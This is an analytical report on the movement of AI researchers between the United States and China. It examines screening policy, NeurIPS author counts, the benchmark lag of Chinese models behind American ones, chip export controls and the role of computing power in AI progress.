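Other cases support the concern about state involvement. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, invited engineers from American aviation companies to give talks in China and tried to obtain designs for jet engine fan blades. An American jury convicted him in 2021. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated in 2018 that China's armed forces had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad since 2007, some of whom hid who they worked for. Proclamation 10043 targets scientists and engineers like these.

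But Ding had worked at Google since 2019, three years before he began copying files. A background check at hiring might have found nothing, and better monitoring of downloads would have been more likely to catch him. Screening by nationality also flags many innocent people when thieves are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 Chinese researchers intend to steal, and a check identifies 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag eight of the 10 and about 500 innocent people. And no check on documents or downloads can stop researchers from leaving lawfully with what they remember, as Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu appear to have done.

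### The case that screening drives people away

Critics of screening rely mainly on surveys and counts of departures. Between December 2021 and March 2022, the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. Kim and Kwan report that 61 percent had thought about moving abroad and 72 percent felt unsafe doing academic research. Forty-five percent were avoiding applying for federal grants, and 86 percent found it harder than before to recruit good students.

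The survey took place while the China Initiative was ending, and people who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer. People who consider moving also often stay. A poll by the journal *Nature* in March 2025 found that about 75 percent of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States, of any nationality, were thinking of leaving, but a far smaller share has left.

The departure counts are better evidence. The table uses Kim's figures, from a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. The last column is the product of the two before it.

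| Year | Departures | Share going to China | Number going to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 900 | 48% | about 430 |
| 2015 | about 1,400 | about 55% | about 770 |
| 2021 | 2,621 | 67% | about 1,760 |

Departures were rising well before the China Initiative began, and Kim reports that they accelerated by 75 percent afterward. The annual number would have reached about 2,400 in 2021 if it had kept growing by 9 percent a year, as it did between 2010 and 2015, or about 2,000 if it had kept growing by 100 people a year. By this rough estimate, 200 to 600 of the 2,621 departures in 2021 were above the earlier trend, and the pandemic may account for some of those.

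Returns to China from the United States were also concentrated in a few years. Kwan counts 11,259 between 2000 and 2021, including social scientists, with 44 percent in the last four years of that period. Kim cites at least 85 scientists and engineers who joined Chinese research institutions between early 2024 and late 2025, more than half of them in 2025. That list includes only well-known moves, across all fields, so it cannot be compared with Kwan's count. The two people Kim describes in detail designed chips at Apple.

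Family is another possible explanation for returns to China. The one-child policy lasted from 1980 to 2015, and the parents of the first only children are now in their sixties and seventies. In a 2024 survey of Chinese graduate students in the United States, 41 percent of those who planned to go home gave family as their main reason, the most common answer. Politics seems to matter as well, since students who had experienced discrimination on campus were 4.6 times as likely to plan to return. Overall, the students were about evenly split between staying and leaving. Kim contrasts this with 2005 to 2015, when 87 percent of Chinese doctoral graduates intended to stay, but the newer survey also included master's students, who have always gone home more often.

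### What is known about AI researchers

The evidence on AI researchers alone gives less support to the idea that screening has driven people out. Most of the researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed were still at American institutions in 2025, after the last years of the China Initiative, the 2020 proclamation and the first months of Trump's second term. Established AI researchers had better job offers in America than most scientists did, and those at companies did not depend on the federal grants that many academics had come to avoid.

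The measures probably have more effect on people who have not yet arrived. Tsinghua's reports on its graduates' destinations show that a much smaller share have gone abroad since the pandemic than before it. Possible causes include closed borders, visa refusals and more good jobs in China. According to Stan, Carnegie China attributes the growing number of researchers who stay in China to job openings and tighter American visa rules, but does not separate their effects.

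Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that, as a problem for the United States, this shrinking pipeline "may ultimately be larger than the departures". In the 2022 conference count, most leading researchers had stayed to work in the country where they went to graduate school, which makes her view plausible. A student who chooses a doctorate at Tsinghua over one at Stanford is therefore likely to spend a career in China, and will never be counted as leaving the United States.

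## Where leading AI researchers worked in 2025

In 2025, for the first time, more authors at the NeurIPS conference worked in China than in the United States. The Economist in March 2026 and Carnegie China in September reached this result separately, and both put China about five or six percentage points ahead. But both also missed many researchers, probably more in the United States than in China.

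### The two counts

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China started with the 25,677 people who wrote the 2025 papers and traced 10,280 of them. According to Stan, their data came from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. Ma and Yang included only people whose histories ran from first degree to present employer. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers and looked up almost 4,000 authors, following MacroPolo's method.

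| | Carnegie China | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 40.6% | about 37% |
| Working in the United States | 34.2% | about 32% |
| First degree from China | 57% | 51% |
| First degree from the United States | 13% | 12% |
| China's stay rate | 69% | 68% |

In 2022, 46.4 percent of leading AI researchers worked in the United States and 27.1 percent in China, according to Carnegie figures reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

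The Economist's five-point gap could be partly chance, because a sample of 600 papers has a margin of error of about 4 points either way by the formula MacroPolo used. However, The Economist also counted first authors, who usually do most of the work on an AI paper, and found 2,152 in China (37 percent) and 1,810 in the United States (31 percent). This was close to a full count, since its figures for all countries add up to about 5,760, nearly the total number of papers.

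Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, from a website that collects conference statistics, gives China a bigger lead, with 12,046 authors to the United States' 9,058. South Korea is third with 1,120. The totals for the eight largest countries add up to more than 26,000, which exceeds the number of separate authors, so some people must be counted more than once. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) compares all the papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 and finds that China had become the largest contributor and was growing faster than any other region.

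### Why the figures differ

The two main counts agree more closely than they seem to. Among researchers placed in either China or the United States, both found 54 percent in China. Their overall shares differ because Carnegie placed 25 percent of authors outside the two countries, while The Economist placed 31 percent there or could not place them. Carnegie's requirement of a full career history may explain its lower figure. The Economist also refers to people working in "Chinese organisations", so it may have counted staff at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as American.

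The number of papers differs too. NeurIPS reports 5,290 accepted papers out of 21,575 submissions, while Carnegie counted 5,823. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) lists three tracks for general research, datasets and benchmarks, and position papers. Carnegie probably included all three.

Carnegie's 2022 figures differ from those MacroPolo originally reported, which were 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China. Ma and Yang may have removed people without full records from the old sample to match their new method. The American share fell 12 points in three years by Carnegie's figures but only 8 by MacroPolo's. China's share rose about 13 points either way.

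The conference accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors also doubled, the number working in the United States rose by almost half even though the US share fell, and the number working in China tripled.

### Where China's gain came from

China's share of the world's leading researchers can grow because more of them trained there or because more of those who trained there stayed. The share of authors who trained in China and work there is the share with Chinese first degrees multiplied by China's stay rate.

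| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with first degrees from China | 46% | 57% |
| China's stay rate | 57% | 69% |
| Trained and working in China | 26% | 39% |
| All authors working in China | 27% | 41% |

The share of leading AI researchers who trained and worked in China rose by 13 points. About 7 points came from a rise in the share who trained in China, and about 6 from a rise in the share of those researchers who stayed to work there. These estimates multiply the change in each share by the average of the other: 11 points by 63 percent, and 12 points by 51.5 percent. The 2022 figures come from a small sample, so the two causes may have mattered equally.

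Neither change alone would have put China ahead. If the stay rate had remained at 57 percent, about 34 percent of authors would have worked in China and about 40 percent in the United States, assuming most of those who left China went to the United States. If the stay rate had risen but the share trained in China had not, about 33 percent would have worked in China and probably a few points more in the United States.

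Foreign recruitment contributed almost nothing. In both years, only about 1% of authors worked in China but had trained elsewhere (the gap between the last two rows of the table).

China trains a larger share of these researchers because of the size of its universities. In 2020 they awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Many of those graduates would have been doctoral students by 2025. Ma attributes the higher stay rate partly to China's AI industry, where he thinks pay is now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

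The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Each figure seems to be the number of the 10,280 researchers who worked in the country minus the number who took their first degree there. About 4,170 worked in China and about 5,900 took their first degree there, a difference of roughly 1,730. Like the ratio of 30 to 1, these figures do not count movements during 2025.

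### Researchers who returned

The Economist found that 12 percent of Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China by 2019, and 28 percent by 2025. In the Carnegie Endowment's follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang, only ten of 100 researchers had gone home. The two studies covered different groups. The Economist included people who studied in any foreign country and people who went home as soon as they graduated, whereas the follow-up began with researchers who already had a place at an American institution, who are less likely to leave.

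Returnees are still a minority of the Chinese-trained researchers in China. The Economist found that three fifths of authors with Chinese first degrees did their graduate study in China, so at most two fifths earned a graduate degree abroad. If 28 percent of those returned, they make up at most 11 percentage points of China's 68 percent stay rate, or about one in six of the people who stayed or returned, and the rest did their graduate work in China.

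China's stay rate has about doubled from a third in 2019. With two fifths of graduates studying abroad, the increase in the share who return, from 12 to 28 percent, would add about 6 points. The rest of the rise came from students who did not leave.

### The leading workplaces

Carnegie ranks Peking University first, Tsinghua second and KAIST, a South Korean technical university, third. Google was first in 2022. Two Singaporean universities entered the top 20, while ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking.

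Other rankings give a different order. AI World, a project linked to a European think tank, put Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking University third, according to KrASIA. Paper Copilot lists Tsinghua with 859, Peking with 607 and Google with 550, followed by five more institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong. KAIST is not in its top eight.

Some of the differences between the rankings come from how they treat people with two employers. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) counted every affiliation on a paper, so a professor who also worked at Google added to both totals. Carnegie's ranking may also favour institutions whose staff fill in their career histories. If KAIST's researchers do this more often than Google's, that would help explain why KAIST ranks so high on Carnegie's list and why Google ranks lower there than on the other lists. It would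 also mean that Carnegie undercounted people at American companies.

China's AI research is spread over many institutions. In 2024, 156 of them each published more than 50 AI papers, according to a study by the data company Digital Science, summarized in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025).

### Missing records and reasons to publish

Carnegie's large sample reduces random error but does not correct for the 60 percent of authors missing from it. Among the 10,280 people Ma and Yang traced, about 660 more worked in China than in the United States. That lead would disappear if, among the other 15,397, the share working in the United States were 4.3 percentage points higher than the share working in China. This is possible, but The Economist counted first authors, which did not require full histories, and still found China well ahead. Missing records are therefore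 unlikely to explain China's lead.

Researchers who never submit a paper are harder to correct for. Scientists at Chinese universities often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, The Economist notes, and Chinese companies may be more willing to publish because they release open-weight models. If the two countries had equal numbers of equally good researchers, and those in China were 19 percent more likely to get a paper into NeurIPS, that would produce Carnegie's ratio.

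However, Chinese academics had the same reasons to publish in 2019 and 2022. The difference in publishing habits can explain why China has since overtaken the United States only if that difference has grown. It probably has, because American companies have become more secretive.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives some evidence that companies are publishing less. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications each year, companies produced 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. Joint work by companies and universities is counted separately, so part of the fall may reflect more collaboration. Companies produce about a quarter of American AI publications but only 18 percent of Chinese ones, so when they publish less, the American count falls more.

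China's lead in the conference count is 6.4 percentage points, or about 1,640 people. The Economist counted 483 contributors to GPT-5, so three or four American teams of that size would close the gap if none of their members published. But many do publish, some of the 483 are not researchers, and ByteDance and other Chinese companies also have staff who publish nothing. Nobody has counted the unpublished researchers in both countries, so it is uncertain whether the United States would lead if they were included.

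### Who works at American laboratories

About 35 percent of the authors at American institutions in The Economist's sample had a first degree from China, as many as had one from the United States. Carnegie found that the share with a Chinese first degree rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The United States therefore depended more on Chinese-trained researchers even as its share of all authors fell.

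Company staff lists include people who publish little. In 2025, half the people on a leaked staff list from Meta's new superintelligence laboratory were from China, according to The Economist. By contrast, 15 percent of the 483 GPT-5 contributors, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

The GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, which lowers the percentage who studied in China. If a third of the people listed did no research and none of that third had studied in China, the share among the researchers would be about 22 percent, still well below the 35 percent in the conference sample. OpenAI may hire fewer Chinese-trained researchers than universities do because of security screening or a different pool of applicants. Someone who moved from China to the United States as a child and took all their degrees there would also not count as Chinese-trained.

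Meta and OpenAI differ too much for either to represent American laboratories as a whole. Meta's list came from a burst of hiring in one summer, while OpenAI's covers a large project that involved many kinds of staff. If other companies are like OpenAI, counting their staff who don't publish would raise the American share of leading researchers and make the American workforce look less dependent on China than it does in the conference data.

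### Students and the most influential papers

Both counts give a doctoral student the same weight as the head of a laboratory. According to Digital Science figures reported by The Economist, 47 percent of China's AI researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. If the same proportions held at NeurIPS, authors with jobs in China would make up about 22 percent of all NeurIPS authors and those in the United States about 24 percent, so the United States would still be slightly ahead.

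That calculation is only an illustration, because in both countries students may make up a larger share of NeurIPS authors than of the field as a whole. Students do much of the experimental work, and most of those in China will probably take jobs there, as most did in the 2022 count. A large number of students is a better sign of China's strength in five years than of who can run a large training run now.

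A conference that accepts a quarter of submissions includes a lot of ordinary work. The 100 most-cited AI publications of each year are a more selective group, and the US lead there shrank between 2021 and 2024. Stanford HAI found that the United States contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China went from 33 to 41.

Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with a part in 15 of the 2024 publications. Some of these must overlap with China's 41, because a paper with authors in several places counts once for each. With Hong Kong included, as in the conference counts, China's total would be between 41 and 56, so it may already have passed the American 46. These figures can also change as papers gather citations.

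There are too few papers at the very top to compare countries. Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team, Princeton and the University of Washington led the three best papers at the 2025 conference.

### Wider counts

Counts that go beyond one conference disagree far more.

| Count | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, using Carnegie's shares | about 10,400 | about 8,800 |
| Active AI researchers, Digital Science | 51,000 | 14,000 |
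| AI authors and inventors, Zeki Data | not counted | 220,520 |

Digital Science figures reported by 凤凰网 would give China more than three times as many AI researchers as the United States, but they are hard to reconcile with the number of authors at NeurIPS. About 8,800 of those authors worked in the United States. If the figures were right, more than 60 percent of active AI researchers there would have had a paper at this one conference, compared with about 20 percent in China. Digital Science probably uses a definition that leaves out many people in American companies. Its estimate for China also rose from 30,000 in July 2025 to 51,000, and it is unclear how much of the increase is real growth.

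Another study, released in Beijing in July 2025, counted 52,000 AI researchers in China in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. Tencent had 992 and Alibaba 633, more than many universities. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes China as closing in on the United States, which implies that the United States was still ahead. The two studies give almost the same number for China but differ on which country has more.

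Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) states that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. The claim relies on data from Zeki, a company that identifies researchers and developers outside China, so it doesn't show whether the United States has more AI talent than China. Zeki's total for the United States is about 16 times Digital Science's, which shows how loosely people use the term "AI researcher".

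Publication data have similar problems. Digital Science found that China received more than 40 percent of the world's citation attention in AI in 2024. Stanford HAI put China's share of AI citations at 20.6 percent, Europe's at 19.5 percent and the United States' at 12.6 percent. Stanford's database listed no country for 39 percent of that year's AI publications, so its shares are probably too low for every country.

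### Two to one by 2028?

The Economist suggests that if the trend of the past decade continues, leading researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028. Between MacroPolo's 2022 count and The Economist's 2025 count, China's share of leading researchers rose from 28 to 37 percent, while the American share fell from 42 to 32 percent. The same changes over the next three years would give China 46 percent and the United States 22 percent.

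China could plausibly reach 46 percent, for example if 62 percent of authors had first degrees from China and its stay rate were 73 percent. Both figures are only slightly above Carnegie's for 2025.

The US share is much less likely to fall to 22 percent. Americans make up 13 percent of authors and 89 percent of them stay, so they account for nearly 12 points of Carnegie's 34 percent. Researchers from other countries account for the other 22 or so points, and their share of all authors would need to fall by more than half in three years. Most established Chinese researchers in the United States have stayed, and their students will keep publishing. However, Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80 percent in the latest year of Zeki's data. If that continues, the US share could drop quickly as older researchers publish less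 and fewer newcomers replace them.

China's gains have also been slowing. Its share rose by 17 points between 2019 and 2022, and by 9 to 13 points over the next three years, depending on the count. A ratio of about 1.5 to 1 between China and the United States in 2028 therefore seems more likely than 2 to 1. Even if the ratio among authors reached 2 to 1, it would be about 1.5 to 1 among those with jobs if students were as common as in Digital Science's data. Counting unpublished researchers at American companies would bring it closer to even.

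## Where the strongest models are made, and the part played by computing power

China had more authors than the United States at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, but American companies still make the strongest AI models. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, though it lists Google's Gemini models as both American and British because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Chinese companies are close behind, even though they have far fewer chips.

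### Scores and rankings in 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and anyone may download it. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes "Attention Residuals" as one of the model's main ideas. The method builds on the shortcut connection that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published in 2015, and lets a layer draw on the results of earlier layers, giving the most weight to the useful ones.

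Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on the market in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). The day after K3's release, scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored higher. K3 came second on a test of office work, in which models turn large collections of files into spreadsheets and presentations. Fable 5 had an Elo rating of 1,574 and K3 had 1,543, which by the standard formula means that Fable 5 would win about 54 percent of head-to-head comparisons.

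Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, scoring 55 on a newer and harder version of the index and ranking fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. 박 (2026) reported at the time, in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* ("Chinese AI Close Behind America"), that the best American model was three points ahead. GPT-6 Astra was two points behind it. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the gap may have widened.

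DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. It scored 81.1 on LiveBench, another collection of tests, while Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model was 3 percent behind the best American one, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). Still, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

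Some testers instead measure the gap in time, by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and 2025, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by six months. It scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a level that GPT-5.5 Pro had passed on April 23, as a reader pointed out in a reply to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

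| Tester | Chinese model | Date | Distance behind the best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, using LiveBench | Best available | May 2026 | about 9 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, using LiveBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | about 3 percent |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 3 points |
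| Epoch AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | about 6 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

In April, Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global (2026), though Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of about 9 percent a month later. Such percentages can be misleading because they depend on the scale. Earlier editions of the Stanford report took this comparison from a leaderboard that uses Elo ratings and asks people to choose the better of two anonymous answers. On a rating of 1,500, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, so people would prefer the leading model about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing the quality of either model.

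A test with a maximum score also makes strong models look alike. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic's scored 83.4, a difference of about 3 percent. But DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, a difference of about 14 percent.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on its index, or four months. A Mozilla report also found a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI separately calculated that the best models had gained 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points would take about seven months, so the best models seem to have improved faster in 2026, perhaps by about 24 points a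 year. A four-month lag therefore means a larger difference in ability than it did in 2025.

The measured lag also depends on release dates. If no Chinese company releases a strong model for three months, the lag can grow by three months and then fall in a day when one is released.

Scores also leave out much of what customers care about. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour on average for each office task and cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. K3.1 Pro is cheaper, costing about a third as much per task as Opus 5.5, according to 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* ("Kimi K3.1 Pro Costs 2.8 Times Less per Task Than Opus 5.5"). But it is slower than average and generated 150 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 87 million for the median model.

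A model can also be strong at some tasks and weak at others. In a joint test by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at attacking computer systems, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests this may be due to distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. If American models refuse to write attacks, a model trained on their answers would have few good examples to learn from. By October, however, DeepSeek ranked second in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the weakness may not extend to all Chinese companies.

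The most reasonable estimate for the lag in released models in 2026 is six to eight months. Epoch AI and CAISI reached it with different collections of tests, and neither relied on a single leaderboard. The three-point and 3 percent gaps are also real, but the models are not interchangeable on some tasks.

### What researchers need chips for

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) describes how research ideas and computing power depend on each other. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and chips are useful only when there are ideas to test. Suppose two laboratories each want to test 100 changes to a training recipe, and each test needs 1,000 chips for a week. A laboratory with 50,000 spare chips finishes in two weeks, while one with 5,000 needs 20 weeks or has to guess which tests to skip. Tencent ran few detailed comparisons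 before training Hy4 and had to rely on judgement.

Chips also limit the size of the final model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3. Training took 2.8 million chip hours, so each chip performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 82 million chip hours, which would take more than four and a half years on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips or about ten weeks on 50,000.

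Companies also need chips to serve users, and chips cannot run experiments while they are doing that. Revenue from a successful product can pay for more chips, but only if the company can obtain them. Models that reason at length make the shortage worse because they generate more tokens, and each token takes computing power.

### American limits on chip exports

The United States has tried to limit China's supply of advanced chips since 2022. It has changed the rules several times, partly because Nvidia kept designing new chips that stayed just within them.

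| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department required licences to sell China chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links between chips. It also restricted chipmaking machines. |
| October 2023 | It dropped the test for links, which brought Nvidia's H800 under the ban. |
| December 2024 | It restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. |
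| January to May 2025 | President Biden's government issued limits for most other countries, to stop chips reaching China indirectly. President Trump's government withdrew them before they took effect. |
| April to August 2025 | The government blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, then agreed to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20, in return for 25 percent. The new rule required a review of each sale and capped the total. |

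Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first set of rules. It calculated about as fast as the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, but its links to other chips ran at less than half the speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and wrote software to work around the slow links. The H20 calculated only about a seventh as fast as the H100, but it had faster memory, which made it useful for generating responses to users.

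The January 2026 rule continued to block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. Chinese officials also limited imports of the American chips that Washington allowed, because they want companies to buy from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Export controls on chipmaking machines and memory make it harder for those suppliers to meet demand.

Chinese companies can also get computing power by renting chips in data centres outside China, and some have used smuggled chips. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning researchers among the American contributions to Chinese models, alongside China's own chips, researchers and data. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, so the strength of a Chinese model is an imperfect guide to the strength of Chinese researchers.

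Bloomberg noted that China's progress had led people to question whether the export controls work, according to 凤凰网. But Chinese models might have been even stronger without the controls. Epoch AI's estimates of the computing used to train Chinese models of 2025 range from about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, compared with 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The estimates for Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 are speculative, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Chinese companies were short of chips.

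### How much computing power each country has

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one, perhaps because more companies share the American total. Research does not speed up in proportion to the number of chips, so Parrack thinks the American laboratory's research would be about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI.

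The advantage is larger for using AI. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else.

These figures are rough because companies rarely say how many chips they own, and smuggled or rented chips are especially hard to count. China could also narrow the difference between laboratories by pooling several companies' chips, an objection Parrack discusses.

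### Better algorithms and more chips

An algorithm here means any method for building a model, such as its design, its training recipe or the way engineers choose its data. A better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same amount of computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026 that algorithms had dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that many of them had used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

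Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. A LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that they may have used more computing power. Outsiders cannot check the figures, but Epoch AI's data support the same conclusion. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek used about a sixth as many for V3, yet the March 2025 version scored 137 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Some of that improvement may have come from distillation or from web pages that contained American models' answers.

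Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are consistent because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the experiments needed to develop a training method can use far more computing power than the final training run. A Chinese company with tens of thousands of good chips could carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations, but it would still need to know how to train the model. It could learn this through its own experiments, from published research, or by hiring someone who already knows.

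Tadepalli uses an equation, taken from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that shows how people and chips combine:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Doubling research labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling chips alone about 1.37 times as fast. Doubling both doubles the speed. A laboratory with 3.5 times as many chips as a rival and the same staff would progress about 1.76 times as fast, which is close to Parrack's estimate. The rival would need about 2.8 times as much research labour to keep up.

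By Carnegie China's figures, China had about 1.2 conference authors for every one in the United States, a much smaller lead than the American one in computing power. If the equation is applied to whole countries, China's lead in authors makes progress about 10 percent faster, while nine times as much computing power makes it 2.7 times as fast. A country does not work as one laboratory, and the exponents are assumptions, so the exact numbers mean little. But the difference is big enough to explain how the United States can have fewer leading researchers and stronger models.

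The equation treats all research labour as alike, but experience can also make up for missing chips. A researcher whose judgement lets a team skip half its experiments has the same effect as doubling the team's chips.

### Models that companies have not released

These rankings cover only released models, and companies often have better ones they haven't released yet. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better internal models than Moonshot and Zhipu, the maker of GLM. He estimates in *GLM-5.3* that Zhipu releases a model within days of finishing it, while the American companies take months. If an American company waits three months and a Chinese one waits a week, a six-month lag between their releases means a lag of almost nine months between the finished models.

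On November 22, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, including an unreleased one, measured on its own computer code. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 50 percent, its loss on that token is about 0.69, and at 80 percent it is about 0.22. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025.

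Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures, which included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's own measure of general ability. However, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model useful. Losses measured on different texts also cannot be compared directly.

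According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Companies currently decide what to reveal, though Anthropic has proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that laboratories report how they divide their chips between uses.

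Even evaluators with access to a company cannot publish everything they see. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, studied how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's own researchers know much of that information and would take some of it with them if they left.

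## What the moves imply for competition between the United States and China

Politicians and analysts have drawn broad conclusions from a fairly small number of moves. They disagree about whether the country with more top researchers will lead in AI, whether one country's loss is the other's gain, whether keeping Chinese researchers out makes the United States safer, and whether any of this will matter once AI systems do most of the research.

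### More researchers and better models

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who ran the Carnegie Endowment count, argue that the number of researchers matters a great deal. They write that the two countries compete most visibly over models and that elite researchers drive progress in models, so the contest is "essentially a proxy competition for talent". Ma repeated the case in an October talk, NCUSCR's *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The Singapore broadcaster CNA made the point more bluntly in its headline, *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026).

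China's lead in conference authors is a reason to expect a lead in models only if the people who write conference papers determine how good the models are, and if nothing is scarcer than good researchers. Both premises are doubtful, because American laboratories employ many people who never submit a paper, and Chinese laboratories are short of chips.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, makes the strongest case that chips matter more than talent. Its *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. A newer count by Epoch AI is more lopsided, with 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The forecasters think that even if China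 ended up with two to four times as much talent as the United States, this would not be enough to make up for having fewer chips, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In their model, a thousand times as much research talent makes progress only 25 times as fast.

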